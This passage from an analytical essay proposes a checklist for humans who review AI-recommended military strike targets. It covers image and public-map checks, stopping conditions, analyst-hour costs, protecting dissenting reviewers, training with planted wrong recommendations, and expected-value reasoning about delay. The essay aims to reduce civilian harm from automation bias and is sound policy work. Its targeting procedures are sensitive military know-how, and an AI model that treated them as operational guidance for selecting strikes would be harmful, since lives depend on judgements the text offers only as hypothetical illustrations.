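These results suggest three rules for a checklist that accompanies a decision aid. Most items should require information that isn't on the aid's own screen. The checklist should specify the condition that stops the process, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to decide in the moment whether a doubt is serious enough. It should also be short enough to finish in the time available, or the reviewer will choose which items to skip.

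*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends much the same for doctors who use AI advice to treat severe infections: an independent first assessment, a structured search for contradictions, and a pause when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition.

In a short checklist for a fixed target that an aid has recommended, the reviewer might start with only the coordinates and the date of the target record.

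| Step | What the reviewer writes down | Independent of the aid? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at the newest image | What the building appears to be, and the image's date | Yes, unless the aid classified the same image |
| 2. Compare it with an image from the date of the record | New walls, entrances, play areas or other changes | Yes, with the same exception |
| 3. Search public maps, websites and business listings | What they show at that location | Yes, unless the aid already uses them |
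| 4. Open the recommendation | The aid's label and the record behind it | No |
| 5. Find who last confirmed the building's use | The organisation, the date and the evidence | No, if the answer comes from the same record |

The team stops if steps 1 to 3 show any sign of civilian use, the newest image is older than the commander's limit, or any line is blank. The target then stays off the list until analysts outside the team have vetted it.

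Steps 1 and 2 both rely on images, so an enemy who disguised the building would defeat both. Step 3 helps because its errors usually have other causes. Steps 4 and 5 show where the label came from and how old it is, but they don't test whether it is correct. A second person should read the lines aloud, partly because electronic lists seem to discourage conversation. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that when crews in the NASA checklist experiments had automated cues, they talked less before deciding.

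Someone using the list would probably have recognised the Minab school, but this is weak evidence for the list because anyone writing one now knows about Minab. Someone using it would be much less likely to recognise a civilian office in a plain concrete block, and the list doesn't cover whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Its cost is easier to estimate. Suppose the five steps take 15 minutes, ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the list catches eight of them. Suppose it also stops 5% of the 990 correct targets, perhaps because a military base has a football pitch:

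- Time to run the list: 1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours
- Targets stopped: 8 + about 50 = 58
- Time to vet them, at two hours each: 116 hours
- Analyst time for each mistaken strike prevented: 366 ÷ 8 = about 46 hours

Only about one in seven stops would be justified, so staff could come to see the list as a nuisance. The list would still take roughly one analyst's working week for each wrong building spared.

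### Staffing, dissent and rehearsed refusal

The demand for those 366 hours of work is greatest at the start of a war. A command can spread the work over the preceding months or keep enough trained analysts to do it quickly, but either way it must pay for people whose value is hard to see in peacetime. Kahn and colleagues also recommend qualification standards that require people to show they understand a system's limits before using it.

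Reviewers must also be able to reject a target. Hay points out that a commander who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI and is wrong can say that they used the most advanced tool available. Training about automation bias won't remove this incentive to follow the AI. The command would have to protect reviewers who reject a target for a stated reason, even when the target later proves valid.

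Airlines faced a related problem with junior crew members and, according to Shively, Lachter and colleagues, developed crew resource management after a number of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. It trains crews to use everyone's knowledge, including by drawing out each other's opinions. An officer on the Vincennes did call out that the aircraft might be an airliner, so permission to speak is not enough. Someone must also be obliged to respond, and a named stopping condition is meant to create that obligation.

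Commanders could check how often reviewers reject targets. If 1% of proposed targets are wrong, a reviewer who has approved 1,000 in a row has almost certainly approved a bad one, since the chance that all 1,000 were right is about one in 23,000. A quota of rejections would be a mistake, though, because reviewers would meet it by rejecting good targets.

Staff can also practise rejecting bad recommendations. Hay wants the Army to include AI in its most realistic exercises and to train units for when it is wrong, manipulated or unavailable, just as they practise with maps and compasses in case GPS fails. Instructors could plant wrong recommendations and see who stops them. They should also plant correct recommendations that look odd, or the exercise will reward people for rejecting everything. They must keep planted targets well away from live systems, since Hawaii's false missile alert began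 as an unannounced drill.

### When delay costs lives

The best objection to slowing decisions down in these ways is that delay also kills people. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in control can increase the risk of accidents by adding to the load on people under stress. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely.

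The aircraft catapult is a good example of when to let a machine run without human intervention. Launches are alike, the physics is well understood, and everyone sees at once whether the aircraft flies. A target recommendation has almost none of these advantages. But with some targets, as with a catapult launch, a person has no time to improve on the machine.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends heavily on the target. Suppose, hypothetically, that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a wrong strike kills 100 civilians, and a 15-minute check catches 80% of the errors. The check saves 0.8 lives per target on average (0.01 × 100 × 0.8). If the target is an empty depot that will still be there tomorrow, the delay does almost no harm. If it is a missile launcher with a 20% chance of firing within those 15 minutes and killing ten people, waiting causes two deaths on average (0.2 × 10), so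 the check does more harm than good.

Even then, a one-minute look at the newest image might be worthwhile. If it caught half of the errors, it would save 0.5 lives on average, while the delay would lose about 0.13 if the launcher were equally likely to fire at any moment in the 15 minutes. A staff can work out such limits for each kind of target before a war, when it is much easier to do so honestly than once the launcher is on the screen.
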